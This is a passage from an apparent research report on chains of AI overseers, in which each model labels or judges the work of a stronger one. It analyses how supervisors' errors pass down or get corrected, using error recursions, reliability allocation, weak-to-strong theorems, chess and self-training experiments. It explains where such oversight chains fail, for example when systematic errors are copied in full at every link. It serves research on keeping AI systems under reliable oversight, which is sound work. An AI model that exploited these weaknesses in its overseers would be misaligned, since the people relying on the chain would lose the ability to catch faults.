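Here a is the factor by which the link multiplies the overseer's error, and b is the new error the link adds. If a is 0.5, the link passes on half the overseer's error. If a is 1, it passes on all of it, as when judge B copies A's three-point bias in full. If a is above 1, the student extends the teacher's mistakes, for instance by treating a whole family of faults as safe after A mislabelled one of them.

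With a = 0.5, b = 0.02 and an anchor that is wrong 20 percent of the time, the error after the first link is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.12. It falls to 0.08 after the second link and 0.06 after the third. The table shows the error in percent for this value of a and three others, with the same anchor and b.

| a | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 10 links | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
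| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4.0 | settles at 4 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | stays at 20 |
| 1 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 40 | grows by 2 per link |
| 1.1 | 24 | 28.4 | 33.2 | 38.6 | 83.7 | grows by more with each link |

To find where the error settles, look for a value that the formula leaves unchanged. Setting e = ae + b gives

e = b/(1 − a)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.02, that value is 0.04. Each link multiplies the error rate's distance from it by a, so the distance shrinks from 0.16 to 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. When a is above 1, the distance grows geometrically instead, and the formula eventually fails because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent.

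When a is below 1, the limit does not depend on the anchor. If the engineers never made a mistake, the error in the first chain in the table would start at zero and rise to the same 4 percent. A link improves on its overseer only if the overseer's error is above the limit.

Correction also undoes the effect of the reversed order. After four links with a = 0.5, the total error is 5 percent, of which 1.25 points come from the anchor, 0.25 from the first link, 0.5 from the second, 1 from the third and 2 from the last, so the most recent link contributes the most, as in calibration. With a = 1.1, the anchor alone accounts for 29.3 of the 38.6 points. The factor a acts as a sensitivity coefficient, because each later link multiplies an early error by a.

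A value of a below 1 does not by itself make a chain useful. Approval chains and flip chains both follow the same recursion. With a 5 percent failure rate at each step, the approval chain has a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, so its error rate settles at 100 percent. The flip chain has a = 0.9 and b = 0.05, so its error rate settles at 50 percent. In the approval chain, a is below 1 only because a chain that has already failed cannot fail again. In the flip chain, a wrong label can also flip back by luck. The limit is also very sensitive to a when a is near 1. With b = 0.02, raising a from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the limit from 20 to 40 percent, and few experiments could measure a that precisely.

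The values 0.5 and 0.02 can come from a theorem. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, studied a student that learns from another model's labels while also giving consistent answers to nearly identical inputs. They proved that

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2cμ/(c − 1)

The number c describes how well connected the examples are. For any small group of examples in a class, the examples close to that group must make up at least c times as much of the class as the group itself. Mislabelled examples then have many correctly labelled neighbours, which make the student more likely to learn the right answer. μ limits how often a tiny change to an input changes its true label. With c = 5 and μ = 0.008, the bound has a = 0.5 and b = 0.02.

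The theorem requires c to be above 3, which is equivalent to a being below 1. It also requires the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of every class, and c can be at most 1 divided by the teacher's error rate on its worst class. A chain would have to meet these conditions at every link, on whatever new material that link covers. Experiments would have to test whether actual models correct their supervisors' errors this well.

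### Fresh data and old data

Links can also lower error by bringing in ground truth. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, derived an exact recursion for a simple language model that learns how often each word follows a given context. Each generation trains on n samples. A share α of them comes from the true source, and the previous generation produces the rest. If R(t) is the expected squared error of generation t, then

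R(t) = R(0) + ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − α)² × R(t − 1)

The added error, R(0), is the sampling error of a model trained only on true data. The inherited error shrinks because mixing in true data multiplies it by 1 − α. This factor is squared in the formula because R is a squared error.

With 1,000 samples per generation and no fresh data, the error eventually reaches 1,000 times R(0), and the model then produces the same word every time. If 1 percent of the samples are fresh, the limit falls to about 48 times R(0), and with 10 percent it falls to about 5 times R(0). No later generation does better than the first unless the samples get larger. If the sample size keeps growing and the share of true data stays above a fixed minimum, the error goes to zero.

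These models don't correct each other, so all the improvement comes from the true data. The equivalent in an oversight chain is verified answers at every link, which are hardest to get where the chain is most needed.

Keeping old data also limits error. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares two ways of training a series of models on each other's output. If each generation's new data replace the old, squared error grows in proportion to the number of generations, as in the a = 1 case. If the data accumulate, the error stays below a fixed bound. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that, for linear regression, the error with replacement grows without limit with probability one.

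To see why, suppose the models estimate a single average, and each generation adds a batch as large as the original. By generation k, the new batch is 1/k of the pool, so it adds 1/k² as much squared error as the first batch did. The inherited error remains, but b shrinks fast enough to keep the total bounded, since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. For estimating a normal distribution, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that the error at most doubles, even if every batch after the first is generated.

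In the software company, this would mean training D on labels from the engineers, A and B, not just C. The result would only partly apply, because the proofs assume that all the data describe the same thing, while the engineers' labels cover small changes and D has to judge large ones.

### When one number hides two kinds of error

The recursion treats all errors alike and gives every link the same a and b. The first assumption is more dangerous because random and systematic errors may persist along the chain at very different rates.

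Suppose A is wrong on 20 percent of changes and no link adds new errors. Random errors account for 12 of those 20 percentage points, and each link removes four-fifths of them. Systematic errors account for the other 8, and every link passes them on in full. B is then wrong on 10.4 percent of changes, so measuring this link would give a value of 0.52 for a. Using that value for four links in a row predicts a final error of 1.5 percent, but the real figure would be 8.0 percent, nearly all of it systematic. The first link removes most of the random errors, so the later links have little left that they can correct.

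One measurement at the start of a chain is therefore weak evidence of the chain's limit. The company would need to measure *a* at several links, separately for each kind of error, as far as it can check the labels.

### Dividing a failure allowance

A developer can also work backwards from the failure rate allowed for the whole chain to the rate allowed for each link. Reliability engineers call this apportionment. In the simplest version, described in Reliability Analytics' *Reliability Allocation*, each of n components in series must reach the nth root of the required reliability. If the company's four-link approval chain may fail at most 1 percent of the time, each link must succeed with probability at least 0.99^(1/4), so it may fail at most 0.251 percent of the time. Dividing 1 percent by four gives almost the same limit, and it keeps the chain's failure rate within 1 percent even if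 the links are not independent.

The same calculation works for the flip chain, except that the root applies to 1 − 2e. To keep the total error of a five-link chain to 5 percent, each link may flip at most about 1.04 percent of its labels.

Equal shares don't account for how hard each target is to reach, which Reliability Analytics calls a prime weakness of the method. If the four approval links now fail 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 percent of the time, equal shares require the first link to halve its failure rate and the last to cut its rate to an eighth. The ARINC method, described in PTC's *Allocation Methods*, sets the shares in proportion to the components' current failure rates. It would allow these links 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 percent, a fivefold improvement for each. This still may not be the division that takes the least effort, since a fivefold improvement could take far more work at the last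 link than at the first.

In a chain that corrects errors, early links can have larger error allowances because later links remove part of what they add. Suppose the chain with a = 0.5 has an anchor that is wrong 20 percent of the time, and the final error after four links may be up to 5 percent. The anchor accounts for 1.25 points of that final error. If the links each account for an equal part of the remaining 3.75 points, the first may add 7.5 points of error, the second 3.75, the third 1.9 and the last 0.9. Larger allowances for early links are risky if their errors are systematic, because an error that passes through every link in full has the same effect on the last model wherever it began.

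Setting an allowance is much easier than showing that a link meets it. If a link passes N independent trials without a failure, its failure probability is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. Showing that a link meets an allowance of 0.25 percent therefore takes about 1,200 trials without a failure. Engels and colleagues cite a US safety target for nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. If a five-link chain had to fail less than once in 10,000 runs, and its links shared that allowance equally, each link would have to fail less than once in 50,000 runs. Showing that would take about 150,000 trials per link without a failure.

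## What one weak-to-strong link does to its supervisor's errors

Whether error in a label chain levels off or keeps growing depends mainly on how much of the supervisor's error each link passes on. Researchers have measured this at single links since 2023. The stronger model usually corrects some of its supervisor's mistakes and copies others, and it is more likely to copy mistakes that are easy to learn as a pattern.

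In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than those labels. This can happen even though training rewards the strong model for agreeing with every label, right or wrong. Suppose model A labels software changes as safe or faulty and is right 80 percent of the time. Model B, trained on those labels, could match all of them by learning to predict A's answers, or 80 percent of them by learning to judge whether each change contains a fault. If B already knows a lot about faulty code from its earlier training, judging the code may take much less learning than working out the gaps in A's knowledge. But if A's mistakes follow a simple rule, such as calling every change with a long description safe, B can easily learn the rule and repeat the mistakes.

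### The first experiments

Burns and colleagues tested this with base models from the GPT-4 family, which had only been pretrained. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. The models had to answer 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, find the best move in chess puzzles, and predict which of several chatbot replies people preferred, a task called reward modelling.

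They scored each student by its PGR, the share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling that it closed. In terms of error rates, this means

student's error = (1 − PGR) × supervisor's error + PGR × ceiling error

This is the recursion from the previous section with a = 1 − PGR. A PGR of 0.1 means the student keeps 90 percent of its supervisor's excess error, the part above the ceiling error.

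| Task | PGR with ordinary training | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | rises |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | falls |
| Reward modelling | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | stays low |

Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to an overseer's job, and it had the worst results.

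Burns and colleagues found methods that improved on ordinary training, though none worked on every task. For the language questions, they added a "confidence loss", an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it made smaller students perform slightly worse. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred. This raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

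### Which mistakes the student copies

Students in these experiments often agreed with their supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right. If a supervisor is right on 70 percent of questions and the student agrees with it on 80 percent, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 10 percent. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence loss worked mainly by making students less likely to copy mistakes.

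In an appendix, Burns and colleagues compared artificial supervisors that made different kinds of errors. With ordinary training, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. The confidence loss could still help when the errors were easy to imitate.

The first link of a real oversight chain, where humans supervise a model, may be harder than the cases tested in these experiments. The students had no reason to be good at predicting a small model's mistakes, but a model that has read a vast amount of human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their results could be too optimistic for this reason.

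They also worry that their students had already seen people discuss similar questions during pretraining, an advantage a superhuman model would not have on superhuman tasks. As a partial check, they had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise a vision model pretrained without classification labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet.

### What later experiments found

The effect has also appeared in open models. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small output layer on each of 154 snapshots saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The layer was trained to judge how helpful or harmless replies were, using labels from models about a seventh the size. Students built on the earliest snapshots failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones succeeded, with gains that eventually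 levelled off. Students also tended to do better when a simple classifier could read the relevant concept from the snapshot's internal activity. This supports the idea that weak labels mostly bring out what the student already knows.

Other results are less encouraging. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning when trained on weaker models' answers to school mathematics problems. The best method Anthropic's agents found also failed to carry over to production training.

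### Mistakes that are costly to fit

Several theories explain when a student will correct its teacher. The theory by Lang and colleagues, like the theorem by Wei and colleagues, relies on correctly labelled neighbours, which are similar examples such as two paraphrases of a film review. The student gives the same answer to most pairs of neighbours, so it can't easily copy a wrong label without also getting the neighbours wrong.

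The theorem measures these connections with a number c. Take any large group of correctly labelled examples that the student gets right. The neighbours of that group must make up at least c times as large a share of the mislabelled examples. If the group contains 80 percent of the correctly labelled examples and c is 0.85, its neighbours include at least 68 percent of the mislabelled ones. A student that treats neighbours alike will get those right too. If it does so everywhere, then for each class of examples

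student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α × (1 − 3c/2)

where α is the teacher's error rate on that class. With c = 0, this is the trivial bound from the previous section. A larger c lowers the bound because more of the disagreements have to be corrections.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that called a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained language model's representation of each review. The table gives error rates in percent on reviews that the rule could label. The student's figures are the worst of five runs, and the bounds come from a slightly tighter version of the theorem.

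| True class | Rule's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Positive reviews | 33 | 37 | 35 |

The same link corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but produced no net reduction in mistakes on positive ones. An average over both classes would hide this difference, and the next link's teacher would be wrong about more than a third of positive reviews.

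The result also depends on how the student represents the examples. A student given only word counts can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the supervisor's rule exactly, including its errors.

### Measuring the gain by the misfit

If a student corrects mistakes by disagreeing with its labels, the amount of disagreement should indicate how much it has improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved this for models that predict numbers and measure error as the average squared difference:

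student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The misfit is the squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

The proof treats every possible set of predictions as a point, with W for the weak teacher, S for the student and T for the truth. The student can reach only some of these points, and training finds S, the reachable point closest to W. The theorem assumes that T is reachable and that the reachable points form a convex set, so every point on the line from S to T is reachable too. None of these points can be closer to W than S is, so the angle at S between the lines to W and T is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from W to T is then at least the sum of the squared distances from W to S and from S to T, which is the inequality above.

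The convexity assumption holds when developers train only the last linear layer of a pretrained model. It generally fails when they train the whole network, as Burns and colleagues did in their main experiments. The assumption that the student can represent the truth requires very good pretrained representations. If the student's lowest achievable squared error is ε, the bound gains a term proportional to √ε. When ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, which could cancel the whole gain in the example. Charikar and colleagues still found that the gain closely matched the misfit in their experiments.

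Misfit is attractive for an oversight chain because a developer can measure it without any ground truth. But disagreement shows improvement only if the assumptions hold. A student that cannot represent the truth may disagree with its teacher and still be wrong. The developer must also measure misfit on fresh examples, because a strong student may show little misfit on its training data. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a strong student can fit almost any weak labels nearly perfectly on that data.

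### How large the gain can be

Neither theorem shows how much better than its teacher a student can become. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) worked this out for a simple two-layer network in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. The first layer turns each input into random features and stays fixed. Training adjusts only the weight the second layer gives each feature. The teacher has few features and trains on true labels until it fits them as well as it can. The student has many more features and trains only on the teacher's predictions. The paper measures squared error, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

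In this setting, the student's error can be about as low as the square of the teacher's. To see why, call the teacher's error L. Because the teacher is the best fit that its features allow, its predictions equal

(1 − L) × truth + noise

and the noise is uncorrelated with the truth. If L is 0.1, the teacher reproduces the truth at 90 percent of its proper size. The missing tenth contributes 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error, and the noise contributes the other 0.09. A student that removed all the noise and kept everything else would have an error of 0.01, the square of 0.1.

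Medvedev and colleagues proved that in linear networks, the student's error falls nearly as the square of the teacher's error. For ReLU networks, they proved only that it falls roughly as the teacher's error to the power 1.49. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) later proved the full square for ReLU networks in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. Their result covers targets with a single degree of complexity and assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian variables, which their simulations support.

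Medvedev and colleagues proved that no student in this setting can do much better, since its error is always at least three-quarters of the square of the teacher's. This limit holds even if the student's features come from pretraining, as long as the weights on those features start at zero. It does not apply if the student's pretrained weights already give good answers to the task, and such a student can be far more accurate than its teacher. Language models may often be in that position, so this is not a firm limit for them.

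### Why it helps to stop early

The student in these theorems removes noise by stopping training early. It learns faster in stronger feature directions. After training time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of what the teacher's predictions contain in a direction of strength λ.

Suppose the truth lies in a direction with λ = 1 and the teacher's noise lies in directions with λ = 0.01. At t = 5 the student has learned 99 percent of the signal and only 5 percent of the noise. At t = 500 it has learned all of the signal and 99 percent of the noise, so a student trained to the end makes nearly the same predictions as its teacher, including the mistakes.

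Oliveira and Paquette write the student's error as the sum of two terms. The first comes from signal the student has not yet learned and falls during training, while the second comes from the teacher's noise and rises. The best time to stop is therefore partway through training. A target with both simple and complex parts may have no good stopping time, because the student would pick up more noise while learning the complex part. The improvement can then be less than quadratic.

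Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models. In reward modelling with a large gap between supervisor and student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training when ground-truth accuracy peaked raised the PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on the language questions. A real chain would have no ground truth for deciding when to stop. On the language questions, using the weak labels to decide gave a PGR about 0.10 lower than using ground truth.

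Limiting the number of labels can also filter out a teacher's noise, as early stopping does. In Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student has exactly the same features as the teacher and trains to the end, yet it can do better than the teacher if it sees the right number of labels. Too few labels don't give it enough signal, and too many can lead it to reproduce the teacher's noise. The paper cites a large 2025 study of language models in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. A company that paid for more labels from model A could therefore end up with a worse model B.

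### Can a teacher be barely better than chance?

The quadratic limit implies that a very poor teacher cannot produce a good student. If the teacher's scaled error is 0.9, the exact form of the limit puts the student's error at at least 0.65. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) appears to prove the opposite. In its model, the teacher's yes-or-no labels are almost coin flips, but the student's accuracy approaches 100 percent as the problem grows.

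The teacher learns from a small set of correct labels and then labels a much larger set for the student. The teacher's labels contain a faint trace of the true pattern, along with errors spread thinly over a huge number of other directions. The student's features make the true pattern more prominent than the teacher's features do, so with enough labels the trace outweighs the errors. With too few labels, the student does no better than guessing. A student with exactly the same features as its teacher gains nothing, so a model can't improve itself in this way.

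The two results are compatible because they measure error differently. In the analysis by Wu and Sahai, a student's accuracy is

½ + (1/π) × arctan(signal / noise)

where signal and noise are the sizes of the correct and incorrect parts of its predictions. A ratio of 0.1 gives an accuracy of 53 percent and a ratio of 10 gives 97 percent. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number changes neither. Squared error, by contrast, depends heavily on size. If the correct value is always +1 or −1 and a student always predicts +0.05 or −0.05 with the right sign, its squared error is 0.90 but it classifies every example correctly.

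Wu and Sahai's measure is more relevant to a label chain that passes on only "safe" or "unsafe". The quadratic limit is a better guide for a judging chain, where each overseer passes on a score, because the size of the predictions matters there. Neither result justifies choosing a nearly random overseer in practice. Wu and Sahai's student succeeds because its teacher's errors are spread so thinly, whereas an overseer that always misses the same kind of fault has errors concentrated on that fault.

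### The supervisor's bias remains

Systematic errors set a floor that more training does not remove, according to a theorem by Yao and colleagues. They study a student whose pretraining has already brought it fairly close to the right answer. As it trains on weak labels, the guaranteed limit on its squared distance from the right answer falls towards

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

The first term comes from randomness in the training steps, and smaller steps (a smaller δ) reduce it. In the second term, φ is the supervisor's bias, the largest systematic difference between the direction in which the weak labels push the student and the direction true labels would, and μ describes how strongly true labels pull the student towards the right answer. Halving the supervisor's bias cuts the second term to a quarter, but longer training and smaller steps don't change it.

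The formula gives an upper limit, so an actual student could do better. In simulations, though, well-pretrained students quickly became better than their supervisor, levelled off, and then slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's error if training went on too long.

Two other papers reach similar conclusions with different models. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a reward model that learns new features as it trains, and its guarantee also stops at a level set partly by the weak model's errors. In Somerstep and colleagues' model, training on weak labels converges to a wrong answer however many labels there are. They also describe an idealised procedure that would find the right answer by combining the weak labels with information already in the strong model, so the necessary information is available but ordinary training fails to use it.

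### What a second link would add

The theorems support squaring the supervisor's error at the first link, which would reduce an error of 0.1 to 0.01. They do not support squaring it again to 0.0001 at the second link, because they assume a teacher trained on true labels, and the second link's teacher trained on the first teacher's labels.

In the example with L = 0.1, an ideal first link produces a student that has removed the noise and predicts the truth at 90 percent of its proper size. All of its remaining error of 0.01 comes from the missing tenth. When this student becomes the teacher, the next student has no noise to remove. It learns the same 90 percent, or less if it stops early, so the error stays at 0.01 or rises.

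Medvedev and colleagues prove a limit for chains of any length in this setting. If the first teacher's error is L, its predictions are at most √(1 − L) times the size of the truth. Training on those predictions never makes a student's own predictions larger on average, so every later model is also too small. Its squared error must be at least

(1 − √(1 − L))²

For L = 0.1 this is about 0.0026, which is 26 times the 0.0001 that squaring twice would give.

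| First teacher's error | Squared once | Squared twice | Lowest possible error after any number of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.086 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0026 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.000025 |

The misfit theorem is more useful for later links because it allows any teacher. If its assumptions hold at every link, squared error never rises along the chain, and the total misfit across all links cannot exceed the first teacher's error. So a chain that starts with an error of 0.20 could not have ten links with a misfit of 0.03 each. The gain could also stop after the first link. If the second student can represent everything the first one could, it can fit the first student's labels exactly, leaving no misfit and no guaranteed improvement.

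Something similar may happen to the connections between neighbouring examples. The film-review rule mislabelled scattered reviews, depending on which word they used, so many of them had correctly labelled paraphrases. A student that gives similar reviews the same answer will tend to make its remaining mistakes on whole groups of similar reviews. If the next student treats the same reviews as similar, there will be fewer correct labels near each mistake, and c will be smaller.

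If language models behave this way, the first link of a chain should correct the most errors. Later links would help mainly where the stronger model has relevant knowledge that its supervisor lacks, or where its errors differ enough from its supervisor's. Burns and colleagues ran a few short chains, which give a first indication of whether this is true.

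## Experiments that run several links in a row

Few experiments have run more than one link. In chess, several small steps have worked better than one large step, but a language model got worse when retrained on its own labels. On very simple tasks, such as copying a string of digits, a model has stayed accurate through about a hundred rounds of labelling its own training data.

### Three links in chess

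In 2023, Burns and colleagues split one large supervision step into three. A small model labelled chess puzzles for a larger one, which labelled puzzles for a third, which did the same for the largest. When supervision took a single step, the students' accuracy levelled off as the gap between supervisor and student widened, but it kept rising with two models in between. The largest students gained the most.

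Chess suits a chain because a single link in chess recovers much more of the gap when the gap is small. Suppose the first supervisor solves 20 percent of the puzzles, and the next three models would solve 30, 40 and 50 percent if they trained on correct answers. One direct step from the first supervisor to the last model, with a PGR of 0.1, brings the last model to 23 percent. Three small steps with a PGR of 0.4 each bring the three models to 24, 30 and 38 percent.

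On the other tasks, single links did about as well across large gaps as across small ones, or better, so splitting the step had less to offer. In preliminary experiments, the chain improved results only slightly on language questions and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues concluded that the method, which they call bootstrapping, can help in some settings but will not be enough by itself to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

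### Accuracy at each link of a longer chess chain

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) ran a longer chess chain with open Qwen3 models. It started with a model of 0.6 billion parameters (0.6B) and ended with one of 14 billion, apparently after four links. The first teacher had trained briefly on 10,000 puzzles labeled with correct answers and found the right move in only 6.9 percent of test puzzles.

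Each student trained on a selection of its teacher's labels, chosen at random in one version of the chain and by a filter in the other. The filter is a small network that reads the teacher's internal activity at the end of an answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. The student trained on the 50,000 puzzles with the highest estimates. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles each student solved.

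| Training | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the 0.6B teacher, no filter | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, no filter | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| One step from the 0.6B teacher, filter | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, filter | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Correct answers to random puzzles | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

Without the filter, the chain fell short of training on correct answers by 6.1 points at 4B, 2.8 at 8B and 0.9 at 14B. The shortfall also shrank when the 0.6B model taught each student directly, from 9.2 points to 3.3 and 1.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from using larger students rather than from the chain correcting inherited errors, and at 14B the chain did only about one point better than direct teaching.

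With the filter, the chain added 4.1 points at 14B. Its last model also did better than a 14B model trained on filtered labels from an 8B teacher outside the chain (46.1 percent), so the earlier links helped.

The filtered students even beat the students trained on correct answers, mostly because the filter chose better puzzles to learn from. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles chosen for the one-step 14B student but replaced the teacher's labels with the correct answers, accuracy barely changed, from 44.1 to 43.6 percent. The chosen puzzles were easier on average, but that doesn't fully explain the gain, since random puzzles of the same difficulty did not help the larger students.

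The filter needs ground truth because it learns from examples of the teacher's right and wrong answers. In chess, 95 percent of the labels it selected from the 0.6B teacher were correct. When a filter was trained on one set of mathematics problems and used on harder, olympiad-level ones, only about 69 percent of the labels it selected were correct. A filter trained on chess and used on general knowledge questions was little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The software company could train a filter on small changes that its engineers had checked, but the filter would probably work less well on the large changes that models C and D have to judge.

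### When a model trains on its own labels

The next model in a chain is supposed to be stronger than its teacher. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) tested what happens when a model instead learns from another version of itself. They used models from 0.5B to 7B parameters and eight sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, planning and science. A smaller model labelled the questions for a larger one, which became more accurate than its teacher. The larger model then relabelled the same questions, and a second version of it was trained on the new labels.

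The second version got fewer questions right than the first, even though the new labels contained fewer mistakes than the weak model's labels. The next model's performance therefore depends on more than the wrong-label rate, contrary to the formula e(n + 1) = a × e(n) + b.

Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence and a lack of variety in the data. As evidence of overconfidence, they point to questions that the weak teacher labelled correctly but its student got wrong. This evidence is indirect, since any imperfect student will get some of those questions wrong. They also argue that a model's own labels stay close to its existing predictions, so repeated training on them makes it more confident without adding much new information. The weak model's labels alone produced the best student, followed by a mixture of both models' labels, and then the strong model's labels alone.

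To fix this, Zhou and colleagues went back to the weak model's labels and chose among them more carefully. They trained a reward model to pick out labels that were likely to be correct but differed from what the strong model would typically produce. They trained the strong model first on the weak model's full set of labels and then on the selected data. They report a significant improvement across the eight subjects, and found that the selected data were both more accurate and less like the strong model's own. The improvement came from using the weak model's labels better rather than from adding another round of self-labelling.

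### Less noise, but also less signal

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) proved in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* that, in a simple setting, repeated self-training first reduces a model's error and then increases it, so there is a best number of rounds.

One study used linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model trains on noisy labels. In each later round, the current model labels fresh inputs and a new model of the same size trains on them. Each round has fewer training examples than the model has weights, so the examples cannot determine all the weights, and the new model loses whatever part of the previous one they do not cover. The lost part includes both noise and signal.

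Suppose there are twice as many weights as examples. Noise is spread over all directions, so each round removes about half of the squared error that the noise causes. The signal lies in a single direction, where the inputs vary much more than in any other, so less of the signal is lost. If the inputs' variance in that direction is s times as large, each round keeps a fraction s/(s + 1) of the signal. With s = 20, that is about 95 percent.

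The total error is the sum of the error from lost signal and the error from noise. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, the lost signal after t rounds of self-training contributes

(1 − (20/21)^(t + 1))²

The exponent is t + 1 because the first model's fit already loses a little signal. The table uses the theorem's formulas and assumes that noise gives the first model an error of 0.50.

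| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The model is best after four rounds. By round 20, almost no noise is left, but the model has lost nearly two-thirds of the signal. With a larger s, the signal lasts longer and more rounds are worthwhile. If s is 1, signal and noise shrink at the same rate, and the total error has no low point partway through.

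Two formulas from the arithmetic of chains apply here. The noise behaves like error in a correcting chain with a = 0.5. The share of the signal lost follows the approval-chain formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ with p = 1/21, because each round loses a little of the signal and later rounds can't restore it.

Wu and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error after each round from the training data, so a developer could choose when to stop without a separate set of correct answers. The method assumes that the original labels contain only random errors. If the first teacher had a systematic error in a direction where the inputs vary a lot, self-training would preserve that error as it preserves the signal.

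### A hundred rounds of harder and harder problems

The longest runs use one small model throughout and give it harder problems, rather than moving to stronger models. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on correct answers to additions with numbers of up to 16 digits, written last digit first. The model then answered 50,000 additions with 17-digit numbers and trained on its own answers, then did the same with 18 digits, and so on. It was still nearly perfect at 100 digits. When copying strings of digits, it went from a length of 10 to more than 120 in about 100 rounds.

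If each round made 1 percent of the remaining correct answers wrong and no later round repaired them, about 63 percent would be wrong after 100 rounds. The model avoided this partly because it could learn the general rule despite some wrong labels. It memorised many of the mistakes in its training data, and its accuracy on those examples fell with further training, but it still solved new and longer problems. It also trained on the original correct answers throughout.

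The same procedure failed on multiplication and mazes unless Lee and colleagues filtered the labels. Mistakes at one length led to more mistakes at the next until accuracy collapsed, a pattern they call an "error avalanche". *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) had described the same problem in a model learning addition. Unchecked errors severely damaged the model within a few rounds, but discarding answers that failed consistency checks largely prevented this.

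To test how much error a run can tolerate, Lee and colleagues deliberately put wrong answers into the addition data and continued the run for five more rounds. The model tolerated wrong answers up to a threshold, beyond which its accuracy crashed. The threshold was higher after 20 rounds than after five. Realistic mistakes, such as a missing digit or one that was off by 1, did more harm than completely random answers, as the evidence from single links would suggest.

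A threshold means that the factor a is not constant but rises with the error itself. For illustration, suppose that

e(n + 1) = 0.01 + 5 × e(n)²

Here a is 5 × e(n), so it is small when there are few errors. A chain that starts with an error of 15 percent improves to 12, 8.5 and 4.6 percent and eventually settles at about 1 percent. One that starts at 22 percent worsens to 25, 33 and 55 percent. The boundary between improving and worsening is a starting error of about 19 percent. The quality of the anchor has a permanent effect here, unlike in a chain with a constant a below 1, because it determines which side of the boundary the chain starts on.

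### How much this says about oversight

The chess chains are the most similar to the label chain in the software company, because each model is larger than the one before. They have only three or four links, too few to show whether error would level off or start to rise later. The hundred-round runs are long enough, but they involve no stronger models, and their tasks have exact rules that a model can learn completely, whereas no such rule exists for judging whether a software change is safe.

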